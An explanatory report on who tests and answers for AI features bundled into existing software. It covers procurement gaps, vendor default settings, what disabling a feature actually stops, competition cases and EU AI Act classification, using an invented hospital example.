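# Who tests and answers for AI features bundled into other software

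## How AI arrives inside software an organisation already has

A bundled AI feature is an AI function that comes with a broader software product or contract and that the organisation did not separately decide to buy. The organisation chose the main product, such as a word processor or patient-record software, often years ago and for other reasons, and the AI was included or added later. The Association of Corporate Counsel, a professional body for in-house lawyers, gives examples from office software: a panel in Adobe Acrobat offers to summarise the open document, Google's Gemini offers to finish a sentence in Gmail, and Microsoft's Copilot sits in the toolbar of Word. Many such features are on by default, meaning they are active unless the customer or user switches them off.

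Most bundled AI features do little harm when they work badly. A clumsy email draft takes a minute to fix. But AI can enter the software of a hospital, a benefits office or a personnel department in the same way, and errors there can harm a patient or a claimant. Ordinary software checks also tend to miss some of the ways AI fails. A risk score can run without any error message and still be wrong for one group of patients because its developer trained it on different ones. Somebody who knows what the feature is for has to test it for such errors before people rely on it. When an organisation buys an AI product separately, someone at least has to raise the question of testing during the purchase, but a bundled feature can go into use without anyone raising it.

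*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Its main subject is shadow AI, the use of AI tools that an employer has not approved, but participants also had difficulty telling when an upgrade had added AI to software their employer had approved. One gave the example of an AI analysis that reveals what a colleague earns by combining information the user could technically already open, so nobody breaks an access rule. The study is qualitative and does not estimate how common these problems are, and the researchers observed no major incident.

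The main UK surveys do not count bundled AI separately, so there are few good figures on how common it is. The nearest official figures come from *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned in early 2025. Among businesses using AI for language tasks, 71% had bought external software or ready-to-use systems, and 14% had developed the AI in-house or adapted existing software. Most of these businesses therefore use another company's product, but the survey does not show how many got it unrequested as part of other software. It also excluded health care and public administration, and its respondents, who oversaw technology in their businesses, could report only the AI they knew about.

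Some evidence suggests that customers find bundled AI hard to understand even when they are looking for it. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) surveyed English councils and found that 61% of those using or procuring outside AI suppliers said that understanding how AI is embedded in a product was a great or moderate barrier. Only a third of councils responded, so the figure may not hold for councils in general.

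### What a purchase sets off

Organisations usually review software because they are about to spend money on it, and three events in an ordinary purchase prompt a review.

To buy new software, someone first has to request a budget, say what the money is for and persuade a manager. Larger purchases then go to tender, in which the buyer writes down its requirements, suppliers answer them, and evaluators compare the answers. A lawyer usually reads the terms, and a security team may question the supplier, before an authorised person signs the contract, which settles who pays if things go wrong.

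None of these steps tests whether the AI is safe, and a buyer can complete them all without learning whether it works. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) describe this problem in American states, where standard procurement evaluates cost and vendor qualifications but agencies often lack the capacity to assess an algorithm. They still call procurement the "first line of defense", because a government can still ask questions and walk away at that stage. They also note that governments now acquire AI through renewals of broader technology contracts as well as separate purchases.

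### Five routes

AI reaches an organisation's existing software by five routes, and each takes away a different part of the purchase.

Some vendors add an AI feature to a product or subscription tier without raising the price, so the customer has no budget request to make. A public body may not need a tender either, because buying rules commonly require little or no formal review below a set contract value. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), a procurement director says these thresholds exist to "triage risk" by dollar value. Dollar value is a reasonable guide to risk for purchases such as furniture, but a zero price gives no information about the risk of an AI feature. The customer may also have no new terms to sign. According to the Association of Corporate Counsel, Gemini is now a core service under the general cloud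 terms in some editions of Google Workspace.

When an AI feature arrives switched on by default, the organisation adopts it by doing nothing, without the approval that a signature normally records. An administrator would have to turn on a feature that arrived switched off, and colleagues could ask why. Security teams at the Australian operators described themselves as at a disadvantage, with some awareness of what vendors had activated but not much detail. Even a customer who paid for an AI product and reviewed it may still find another function running that nobody discussed.

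Vendors can add an AI feature by update during a contract, after the organisation has held a tender and signed for a product without it. In a panel discussion recorded in IPWatchdog's *From ‘Sneaky AI’ to ‘Ontology’* (2026), Stephanie Curcio, co-founder of the AI vendor NLPatent, calls this "sneaky AI". She reserves "embedded AI" for functions so deep in a product that users may not notice them. Customers have the most bargaining power before they sign. Kim and Kesari report that the state AI contracts in one American dataset last seven years on average. If a vendor adds a feature three years into a seven-year contract, the customer has four years left and little leverage. Updates can also change an AI feature that the customer has already reviewed. One Australian participant complained that vendors "change the model whenever they want".

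**Built on another company's model.** Many vendors send the customer's text or data to a model that another company developed, and show the result inside their own product. All three purchase events may take place, but only between the customer and the vendor. The hospital or agency has no contract with the model developer, and must ask the vendor about training data or known weaknesses, which the vendor may not know.

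**Given as a trial or gift.** A vendor may offer a module free for some months, or a foundation or university may donate a tool. There is then no budget line or tender, and often the only sign-off is a click accepting the vendor's standard terms. Some of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied still sent gifts through central review, while in others employees could start using free tools without telling anyone. When a trial ends, the price triggers a review, but by then staff may have arranged their work around the feature.

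A single feature can arrive by several routes at once. A free update that is on by default and runs on another company's model arrives without a budget line, a tender or an approval, and the customer can question only the vendor, not the model's developer.

At a round table on AI in local government, reported by The MJ, a guest argued that councils' existing software held a great deal of AI they were not using and that they should make sure it was turned on. Confidentiality is a good reason to do so. Several of the Australian operators supplied approved assistants, most often Copilot, so that staff would stop pasting documents into public chatbots, and an assistant inside a product with a negotiated contract and security controls is probably the safer place for those documents. Confidentiality is a much weaker reason to turn on a feature that scores or ranks people, because the main danger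 there is a wrong output, and keeping that output inside the organisation's own systems doesn't make it any less wrong.

### Who can see what, and who can change it

Six parties stand between the AI model and the person it affects. The table gives the usual position of each; contracts and products vary.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer: built the underlying model | Training data, general test results | The model, and when to replace or withdraw it |
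| Vendor: supplies the software, and may also be the model developer | The product's design, its own tests, which customers have the feature active | The default, the instructions for use, the choice of model |
| Reseller: sells the software on | Licences, prices, contract papers | Some contract terms, seldom the product |
| Using organisation: the hospital, agency or firm | Its own data and cases, how its staff work, the vendor's release notes | Whatever settings the vendor provides, and its rules for staff |
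| Staff | The output on the screen and the case in front of them | Whether to act on the output |
| Affected person | Often only the result | Very little, short of a complaint or a claim |

The people who know the model and the people who know the circumstances of its use are at opposite ends of the supply chain. The developer may never learn that its general-purpose language model now summarises the charts of elderly patients. A nurse who knows those patients well may not know which model wrote the summary, or even that a model wrote it. The organisation using the software is usually the only party that could compare the outputs with what happened to its own patients, clients or employees, but it can do so only if it knows the feature is there.

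Curcio calls the arrangement an "accountability waterfall", in which risk flows downstream and responsibility becomes less clear at each step. This is a practitioner's description from a conference panel, not a research finding, but it fits what the Australian operators reported. One participant could not tell which model was running at a given time. An organisation in that position would struggle to reconstruct an error afterwards, let alone prevent it.

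### Evaluating, deciding and answering

People often ask who is "responsible" for an AI feature, and the word covers three different jobs.

Evaluating a feature means gathering evidence on whether it works well enough for a particular use in a particular place. Deciding means using the authority to switch it on, limit it or switch it off. Answering for harm means bearing the consequences when the feature fails, by explaining the failure to a regulator or court, compensating the injured person, reporting the incident and fixing what went wrong.

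In a well-run purchase, the buyer demands evidence, an authorised person uses it to decide, and the contract records who will pay for any harm. Bundling can separate these three jobs. The vendor may have evaluated the feature in general, on other customers' data, and has made the first decision by choosing the default setting. The using organisation has evaluated nothing and, as far as its records show, decided nothing, yet a patient or an employee who is harmed will probably turn to it first.

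This does not mean the organisation should do all three jobs itself. A small clinic cannot audit a language model, and a vendor cannot know how every ward uses its product. But each job needs its own evidence, because a vendor can test a feature that nobody at the hospital has approved, and an administrator can approve one that nobody has tested.

### Three bodies of law

Product regulation puts safety duties on those who supply and use a product. The EU AI Act, for example, grades AI systems largely by their purpose. It divides the duties between a "provider", roughly whoever develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and a "deployer", roughly the organisation that uses it.

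Medical-device regulation applies to software that functions as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration considers each function separately, so one part of a large product can be a device while the rest is not. Separate federal rules cover patient-record software.

Procurement law governs how public bodies spend money. They must generally advertise contracts above certain values and compare bids against criteria published in advance.

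Whether product and device rules apply depends on what a system does and what its supplier intends it for, and they can apply whatever the price. Procurement law depends on a contract and its value. A free update may therefore fall entirely outside procurement law and still carry duties under product and device rules.

### The hospital example

In this invented case, a public hospital three years ago bought software that handles patient records and staff rotas. The tender did not mention AI, and the contract has several years left. One night the vendor installs a free routine update that adds three AI features. All three are on by default, and an administrator can switch each of them off.

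Feature A is a chart summary. When a doctor opens a patient's record, a paragraph at the top condenses the notes, test results and medicines. The vendor uses another company's language model to write it. If the summary leaves out an allergy, a hurried doctor may prescribe the wrong drug.

Feature B scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. It calculates the score from vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts the nurse when the score passes a set level. The vendor built the model itself, using records from other hospitals. The feature can fail by missing a patient with sepsis, or by raising so many false alarms that nurses stop responding to them.

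Feature C ranks the hospital's own employees by suitability for shifts and promotion, using rota, absence and performance data. A nurse who has taken a long sick leave might drop down the list without learning why.

The update notes list all three features under "improvements". The hospital has tested none of them, and no one there has signed anything since the original contract. By the next morning, doctors are reading the summaries, nurses are receiving the alerts, and a ward manager filling a night shift sees a new column on the rota screen.

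## Finding a feature and establishing who switched it on

The vendor notified the hospital of the three new AI features only through an entry in its update notes. Someone has to find such features before anyone can test them or switch them off. The work starts with a list of software and ends with a named owner for each AI function, and each step uses the results of the previous one.

### From a software list to a named owner

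The search starts with a list of the software the organisation already runs, including phone apps, browser extensions and anything a department pays for itself. Many organisations keep such a list for licensing or security, but it usually names products, not the functions inside them. The hospital's list might have one line for "patient records and rotas", which would be accurate but reveal none of the three features. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and work on code, sells an AI assistant called Copilot both as an app and as a command-line tool. Each has its own policy, so a customer can allow one and block the other, and a single entry for "Copilot" cannot record that. If staff describe a function that is missing from the list, the list is not detailed enough.

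The law firm Marks & Clerk recommends a "live" inventory and suggests that vendors' release notes, rather than fixed dates, could trigger reviews. But the release notes for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, ran to about 121,600 words in November 2026, and the newest entry covered a single week. Few hospitals could spare someone to read all that. Marks & Clerk's solution is to map in advance which products handle sensitive data and immediately review any new AI feature in those products, whatever the vendor calls it.

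Headings in release notes are a poor guide to which changes matter. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) announced several changes to Copilot "policies and billing", including a merger of three Copilot services under one policy. In *Copilot-Umbau*, Cornelißen (2026) pointed out that the merger would also end a 28-day limit on keeping chat data, which GitHub would then store permanently. An administrator scanning for new features would have missed this. Some changes never appear in the release notes, and an administrator may first notice them when a setting has moved or stopped working.

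Subprocessor notices can fill some of these gaps. A subprocessor is a company that a vendor hires to handle its customers' data, so a vendor that sends text to another company's model will normally list that company. A new AI company on the list, with no matching entry in the inventory, suggests an overlooked feature. The Association of Corporate Counsel advises customers to ask whether the vendor lists AI subprocessors separately. At the hospital, such a notice might reveal the chart summary (A), which uses another company's model. It would not reveal the sepsis score (B), because the vendor built that model itself.

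Release notes describe what a vendor planned for its customers in general. To learn what is running in one organisation, someone has to open the administrator pages and record every AI setting. People often stop looking after they find one switch. Microsoft's Copilot can use models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, as well as OpenAI's. For customers in the EU, EFTA countries and the UK, Microsoft leaves the general switch for Anthropic's models off by default. These customers have another setting for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, which Microsoft describes on a different page. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, a copy of a Microsoft notice, lists that setting as on by default for some customers. If they kept it on, Excel and PowerPoint processing would move outside Microsoft's EU Data Boundary from 4 May 2026. An administrator who read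 only one of these pages could not be sure whether documents were leaving the region.

Even a complete set of settings may not match what staff see. Microsoft releases Copilot features to some users in an organisation before others, so an administrator may not see the same features as a colleague. On GitHub, a person may have access through two organisations within one company. If their policies differ, the less restrictive one usually applies, so a feature that one department has turned off may still be available to its staff through another. Microsoft's list of policies for its Copilot app on Windows covers version 146 or later, and older versions may not follow them all. An administrator can check for these differences by signing in as an ordinary user in several departments. The inventory is wrong if a button appears for a feature that the settings page shows as off.

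### What the feature inherits

Once someone has found a feature and its settings, the inventory should record which data the feature can read, where that data goes, how long it is kept and what the feature can change. An assistant inside office software usually has the same permissions as the person using it, but it can search in seconds through files that the person would never have opened. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering" and recalls the AI searching freely across SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files. Old mistakes in file permissions do no harm while nobody notices them, but they become a problem when an assistant can quote the files. An answer that draws on another department's documents suggests that the inventory has missed some of the data the assistant can read.

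Connections to other systems are easier to overlook. GitHub's Copilot can use MCP servers, programs that link an AI assistant to tools and data outside the product. Convective, a consultancy that sets up such tools, says in *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22* that the MCP policy is the setting with the most reach and the one it would never leave to a default. The inventory should also note whether the logs record which model produced each answer. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) criticised the lack of audit detail when an earlier Copilot research tool used Anthropic's models.

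For the hospital, the record would show that the chart summary sends patients' notes to an outside company and that the sepsis score can interrupt a nurse with an alert. The staff ranking (C) reads absence data, including sick leave, which employees probably reported so that someone could cover their shifts. Ranking them for promotion is a new purpose for that data, even though it never left the system.

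The last step is to name an owner for each feature. Organisations often name the IT administrator who controls the switch, but that person can't judge whether a sepsis alert is any good. The hospital needs a clinician to own the sepsis score, a personnel manager to own the ranking, and an administrator who will act on their instructions the same day. Marks & Clerk recommends a quick process for evaluating a new feature, disabling it if necessary and telling staff the decision. Convective adds that the organisation should record why it chose a setting. GitHub warns that settings drift when too many people can change them, and tells customers to review who has that access and to monitor the audit log. A feature has no real owner if its setting is still the vendor's default and nobody can explain why.

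### A default is a decision

A vendor makes a deployment decision when it ships a feature switched on, because the feature then reaches the staff and cases of every customer who doesn't switch it off.

Whether an AI feature is on can depend on a setting that nobody has touched. In November 2025, GitHub (2025) corrected an error in its Copilot policies for large customers, whose accounts can contain several organisations. After the correction, if a customer had not configured a policy for its whole account, that policy would default to disabled in each organisation. GitHub said it wanted to keep policies restricted until an administrator explicitly allowed or delegated them.

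In 2026 GitHub changed its defaults so that Copilot's AI models and features would turn on unless administrators chose otherwise. GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), published in July, gave administrators 28 days to review their settings before unconfigured models began to follow a new default, which was set to enabled. On 24 September GitHub announced the same approach for Copilot's features. According to Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026), administrators again had 28 days, until 22 October, to choose between enabling new features, disabling them and letting each organisation decide. If they did nothing, eligible features they had never configured would turn on, and future ones would be on by default.

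The change covered features already in general release, including Copilot's automated code review and its use of MCP servers. Previews stayed off unless a customer opted in. GitHub promised to keep every explicit choice administrators had already made, and showed them a banner with the number of unconfigured policies. This was far better notice than the hospital received, but an administrator still had to see the banner, understand it and act within four weeks. Digital Matters notes that neither the announcement nor the documentation listed every feature affected.

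An explicit choice offers some protection, but vendors can change what it means. GitHub Models is a service for trying out AI models, and selecting "Enabled" for it once let a company's organisations turn it on if they wished. In July 2025, GitHub changed "Enabled" to mean that the service was on everywhere and organisations could not disable it (GitHub, 2025). An "Enabled" entry in a customer's records could therefore refer to either decision, depending on whether it was made before or after the update.

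Microsoft's defaults vary by region. itelio's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to customers, gives 7 January 2026 as the date Anthropic's models would turn on for many commercial customers, while the general switch stayed off in the EU, EFTA and the UK. Microsoft used the same regional split when it brought the models to document editing in Word. Customers in some countries therefore had to opt in to the same models that were on elsewhere unless customers opted out. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* lists a further change for 9 December 2026, when Claude is due to turn on by default in Copilot.

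A vendor can fairly say that the customer makes the real decision only if the customer knows about the feature, someone has the authority to change the setting, and there is a setting to change. GitHub turned on Copilot's "agent mode" in code editors for all users before it gave administrators a way to control it (GitHub, 2025). When it added the control, it set it to enabled to avoid disruption. Microsoft tells customers in a support article that Copilot features in general release in Power Platform, its tools for building business apps, are on by default and that only Microsoft Support can turn them off. Customers could turn off unfinished preview features themselves, so they had less direct control over the finished ones. City officials in the United States have also found it hard to refuse features that vendors add.

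GitHub seems to see the weakness in treating silence as consent. It said in *Global model policy generally available* (2026) that it was considering making every customer choose, so that each policy would reflect "an explicit, intentional choice rather than an inferred one". Until a vendor does this, the inventory needs to distinguish features the customer chose to have on from those that are on because nobody changed the setting. At the hospital, all three features belong in the second group. The vendor switched them on, and the hospital makes its own decision only when someone there learns of them and chooses whether to leave them running.

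### What "off" means

Turning a feature off may hide its button, stop the model from processing data or block its access to certain records. Vendors sometimes combine these different effects in one control.

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the button | Staff starting the feature from that screen | Processing in the background, or the same feature in another app |
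| Disabling processing | New outputs from that feature or model | Other AI features with their own settings; storage of earlier outputs |
| Removing access to data | The feature reading those records | The feature working on everything else it can reach |

SharePoint shows how the first and third can look alike. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery setting removes the Copilot button and other AI menus from chosen sites and limits how far content from those sites appears in company-wide search and Copilot's answers. *Microsoft plans to enable Copilot in SharePoint on all sites* (Asböck, 2026) quotes documentation in which Microsoft says only that the restriction helps to "reduce the likelihood of accidental discovery" while the customer reviews its permissions. The setting does not change who may open a file, so an employee who should never have had access keeps it until the organisation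 changes the permissions on the site itself.

Asböck also found that some older opt-outs were about to expire. While Copilot in SharePoint was in preview, administrators could use typed commands to exclude certain sites or the whole organisation. Microsoft planned to stop honouring those settings after 1 November 2026, and in late September Asböck found the change only in updated documentation. To stay opted out, an organisation would have to opt out again using different controls. The inventory should therefore record that a feature is off and how someone switched it off.

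Disabling processing can have a narrower effect than it sounds, or a broader one than the customer wants. If an administrator turns off Anthropic's models in Copilot, Copilot still works with OpenAI's. Before GitHub's merger of its three Copilot services took effect, Hyrax, a software company, described the opt-out as all-or-nothing and advised customers to decide whether they would accept that to avoid the longer storage of chats.

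Hiding a score may not stop the software from calculating it, and in a hospital that could affect patients. An administrator might hide the sepsis score from the nurses' screen while the software keeps calculating it. If a patient then deteriorates, the hospital's records may contain a high-risk warning that no nurse saw. Hiding the staff ranking would be just as unsatisfactory if the rota software still used it to decide whom to offer a shift. The administrator needs to ask the vendor whether the calculation stops, and then check for new scores after the change.

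Politico reported in February 2026 that the European Parliament had disabled built-in AI features, including writing and summarising assistants, on the work devices of members and staff. According to the report, its IT department had told members that some of these features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could have handled itself. The department was still assessing how much data left the devices and thought it safer to keep the features off until it knew. Email, calendars and other everyday applications were unaffected. The Parliament was gathering evidence before accepting the AI features, as a careful buyer would. However, a device setting may not block an AI feature that runs on a vendor's servers and appears inside an ordinary web page.

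### The case for leaving features on

Vendors have reasonable arguments for switching features on by default. GitHub said in *Simplified Copilot model enablement experience for individual users* (2026) that making new models available to individual users without a change of settings would reduce friction and remove doubt about which models they could use. For companies, GitHub argues that defaults give staff the latest features without work by an administrator. This matters most to small organisations, because a clinic with no IT department, for example, may never find a useful feature that arrives switched off.

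Opting out also creates work. GitHub is withdrawing ten Copilot models between mid-November and 18 December 2026. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* explains that the replacements switch on by default. Administrators who turned that default off have to approve replacements themselves, or their programmers may be left with fewer models.

Security is vendors' best argument for automatic updates, but it justifies only installing repairs automatically, not switching on a new function that scores patients. Customers remain exposed to a flaw that attackers could use until the repair is installed, and some would never get round to installing it themselves. A vendor can install the security fix at once and leave the new function in the same update switched off.

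Whether other features should also be on by default depends on what happens when they are wrong. A programmer can reject a poor Copilot suggestion before it reaches anyone else, but a sepsis score affects nurses' attention from its first alert. The clinics that benefit most from having no setup to do are also the least able to notice that the score is inaccurate. GitHub itself leaves off previews, open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), and models outside its data-retention agreement. Those exceptions depend on a product's maturity and data terms, and a hospital would also need one based on what the output is used for.

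A sensible rule for customers is to accept defaults for security repairs and low-stakes conveniences, but to keep any feature that scores, ranks or advises on people switched off until its owner has approved it. An administrator can set this in advance if the vendor's controls allow it. GitHub, for instance, lets a company switch off default models in just those organisations that have stricter compliance needs. Otherwise, the customer may need a contract clause that requires notice and gives it a right to opt out.

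### What competition and consumer law can do

Customers who object to bundling sometimes look to competition law, which can stop a dominant company from using one product to force another on customers or shut out rivals. Consumer law can stop a company from misleading people about their options. Authorities have used both kinds of law against bundled AI.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025 over its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans. After adding Copilot, Microsoft had raised the yearly price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. The ACCC alleged that Microsoft led about 2.7 million subscribers to believe they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but according to the ACCC, subscribers saw it only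 once they had started to cancel. Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to a Classic plan.

Italy's competition authority opened a case against Meta in July 2025 for adding its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp without users having asked for it. The authority was concerned that Meta might be using WhatsApp's popularity to push its assistant ahead of competing ones. It later widened the case to WhatsApp's new business terms, which barred rival general-purpose chatbots, and in December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend those terms during the investigation. The European Commission opened its own case that month, covering the exclusion of rivals in the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures because its preliminary view was that the exclusion broke EU competition rules. Meta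 responded in March by offering to admit rival chatbots in Europe for twelve months if they paid a fee. As of March 2026, the Australian case and both cases against Meta were still awaiting final rulings.

These cases protect choice and price rather than safety. The ACCC can seek penalties and refunds for subscribers, but its case does not depend on whether Copilot's summaries are accurate. If WhatsApp has to admit rival assistants, users will have more chatbots to choose from, and any of them may give bad medical advice. Choice can help safety indirectly, since a customer who can keep the old product without the AI has a practical way to refuse it. But the hospital would find little in these cases to use. It is not a consumer, its update was free, and its vendor may be too small to count as dominant. It objects that nobody has tested the sepsis score on its patients, and a choice of competing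 scores would not change that.

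## Who is the provider under the EU AI Act, and is the feature high-risk?

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to test it before supplying it. To learn whether that duty applied to the AI features it has found running, the hospital has to work out who the provider is and whether each feature is high-risk.

The most detailed official help is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but national authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives 23 July as the closing date for comments. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, but the law firm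 SRD Rechtsanwälte's guide, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, mentions no formal timetable. Anyone classifying a feature should first check whether a final version has replaced the draft.

### Whose AI system is it?

The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that only applies rules people wrote does not qualify, even if its vendor calls it AI. For example, many hospitals use early-warning scores that add fixed points for pulse, temperature and breathing rate, and software that adds up these points would probably fall outside the Act. The sepsis score (B) is an AI system because its vendor trained a model on other hospitals' records. The chart summary (A) also qualifies because it runs on a language model. The staff ranking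 (C) qualifies because, in the example, it learned from past data which employees count as suitable. If it only subtracted days of absence from shifts worked, the Act would not apply.

A company is the provider of an AI system if it develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. At the hospital, the vendor is the provider of all three features. This includes the chart summary, because the vendor designed that function and sells it under its own brand, even though another company built the language model. That company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which the Act regulates separately. A reseller that only passes the software on is a distributor and has lighter duties.

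A vendor cannot avoid a provider's duties by giving a feature away, because Article 3 of the Act covers supply "whether for payment or free of charge". The European Commission writes that an AI system can be high-risk whether its supplier delivers it as a software update, an add-on or a remote service. In law, the vendor supplied three AI systems on the night it installed the update. A university that donates a tool under its own name can be a provider too, because the Act also covers supplying a system directly to its first user.

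### What the feature is for

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The vendor's update notes listed the three features only as "improvements", but an authority would also read the help pages and the sales presentation.

The provider has to judge a system's purpose before supplying it. According to the European Commission, a system can be high-risk even if nobody is using it. The default setting therefore doesn't affect classification, so a staff-ranking feature is high-risk even if it is supplied switched off, although it can do no harm until someone activates it.

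A staff ranking has an obvious purpose, but a general assistant can both draft letters and compare job applicants. DLA Piper reports that organisations therefore regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft, the answer depends on how the provider presents the system. If the provider's materials describe a tool as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the tool's intended purpose, making it high-risk. This applies especially where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

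The Commission considers a bare exclusion in the terms of service insufficient to avoid this result if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. For example, banning recruitment in the terms is not enough if the sales video shows the feature ranking CVs. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

This reading closes an obvious loophole, but vendors have a respectable argument against it. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and it has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. A provider that never mentions recruitment has arguably not specified it, even if that use is easy to foresee. The Commission comes close to merging the two terms when it relies on foreseeability to infer a purpose the provider hasn't stated. A court might side with the vendors if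 a product's materials are merely vague, but it would be much less likely to if the materials advertise a use that the terms forbid.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route, in Article 6(1), is based on existing product-safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and if the relevant law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. Some of these laws let a manufacturer that follows official standards do the assessment itself. In the European Commission's view, the system is still high-risk if the manufacturer takes that option.

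In July 2026 an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, automation or efficiency is not a safety component. Building a system into a regulated product does not by itself make it one either. Lawmakers feared that without this clarification the high-risk category would include more systems than the risks justified.

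A new Article 6(1b) limits the change by bringing back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. In the Commission's draft, which predates the amendment, AI that tunes the flame in a household gas appliance to save energy is a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide. AI that plans heating times around a family's habits is not, since the worst result is a cold house or a high bill. A vendor that describes its feature as a convenience therefore still has to consider what could happen if it fails.

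The second route, in Article 6(2), uses a list of sensitive purposes in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, but only the specific uses named under each area count. Health care appears in a few entries, such as emergency patient triage, but isn't a separate area, so much hospital AI can be high-risk only through medical-device law.

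According to the European Commission, a feature can still fall under Annex III even if it only advises and a person always decides, because human involvement does not change what a system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

Article 6(3) does exempt some Annex III systems that have little influence on the final decision. A provider can use this exemption if its system does one of the following:

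- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
- improves the result of work a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment;
- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate someone's performance, health, reliability or similar traits. It also doesn't apply to systems that are high-risk through the product-safety route. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but it must write down its reasoning before supplying the system and must register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. The Commission encourages customers to look up the entry. A hospital can do this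 quickly, and a missing entry indicates a problem if the vendor claims the exemption.

In a software suite, it can also be unclear where one AI system ends and another begins. A vendor could split a staff-ranking tool into a module that gathers attendance records, another that calculates scores and a third that displays them, and then claim the exemption for the first and the third. The Commission would assess the modules as a single system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. In an article from the law firm Pinsent Masons, a lawyer named Horion calls this a helpful signal that rules out "artificial" splitting. A module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the decision. A spelling checker would not become high-risk just because the same suite also ranks staff.

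### What the provider must do before supply

The provider of a high-risk system must identify and reduce its risks, check the quality of its training and test data, write technical documentation, and give customers usable instructions. It must design the system to keep logs, allow human oversight, and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. It also needs a quality management system. Before supplying the system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that it meets the requirements, and add the CE mark. It must register most Annex III systems in the EU database.

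Among Annex III systems, the Act requires independent assessment only for some biometric ones, so the vendor of a staff-ranking tool assesses its own tool. The Act also doesn't require the provider to repeat its tests at every customer. The provider has to choose data that suit the system's intended setting, but a vendor can do that without data from a particular hospital that uses the system.

### Classifying the three features

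The sepsis score (B) is high-risk because of its medical purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease, and a sepsis warning fits that description. Under the regulation's Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Missed sepsis can kill, so the score probably belongs in one of the two higher classes. Every class from IIa upwards requires the involvement of an independent assessor, called a notified body, so the score meets the second condition of Article 6(1).

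According to the European Commission, an AI system embedded in another product can still be a product itself if its supplier places it on the market independently, it has its own intended purpose, and product law regulates it directly. The hospital's vendor would gain little by arguing that the score came in an update to the record system and so was never marketed independently. If that argument held, the medical purpose would belong to the record system, and the vendor would have turned the whole system into a medical device.

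A hospital might also use such a score to decide which patients in its emergency department to see first. The Commission treats an emergency triage tool as high-risk under Annex III if the tool is not a medical device. If it is a medical device, the Commission treats it as high-risk under Article 6(1) when it meets that article's conditions.

The staff ranking (C) is the most straightforward of the three. Annex III covers AI for decisions about promotion, for allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring or evaluating employees' performance. One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system is a shift scheduler that ranks workers using their punctuality, missed shifts and ratings. The hospital's feature ranks staff in much the same way, using absence and performance data. It also profiles employees, so the vendor cannot use the exemption,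 even if ward managers are free to ignore the ranking.

The vendor could redesign the feature to assign shifts only by staff members' stated availability and required qualifications, which would put it outside the employment entry. Alternatively, the vendor could limit it to compiling attendance records into a monthly report for managers, which would fall within the entry but could qualify for the exemption. Both versions would still help to fill a night shift without moving a nurse down a list for having been ill.

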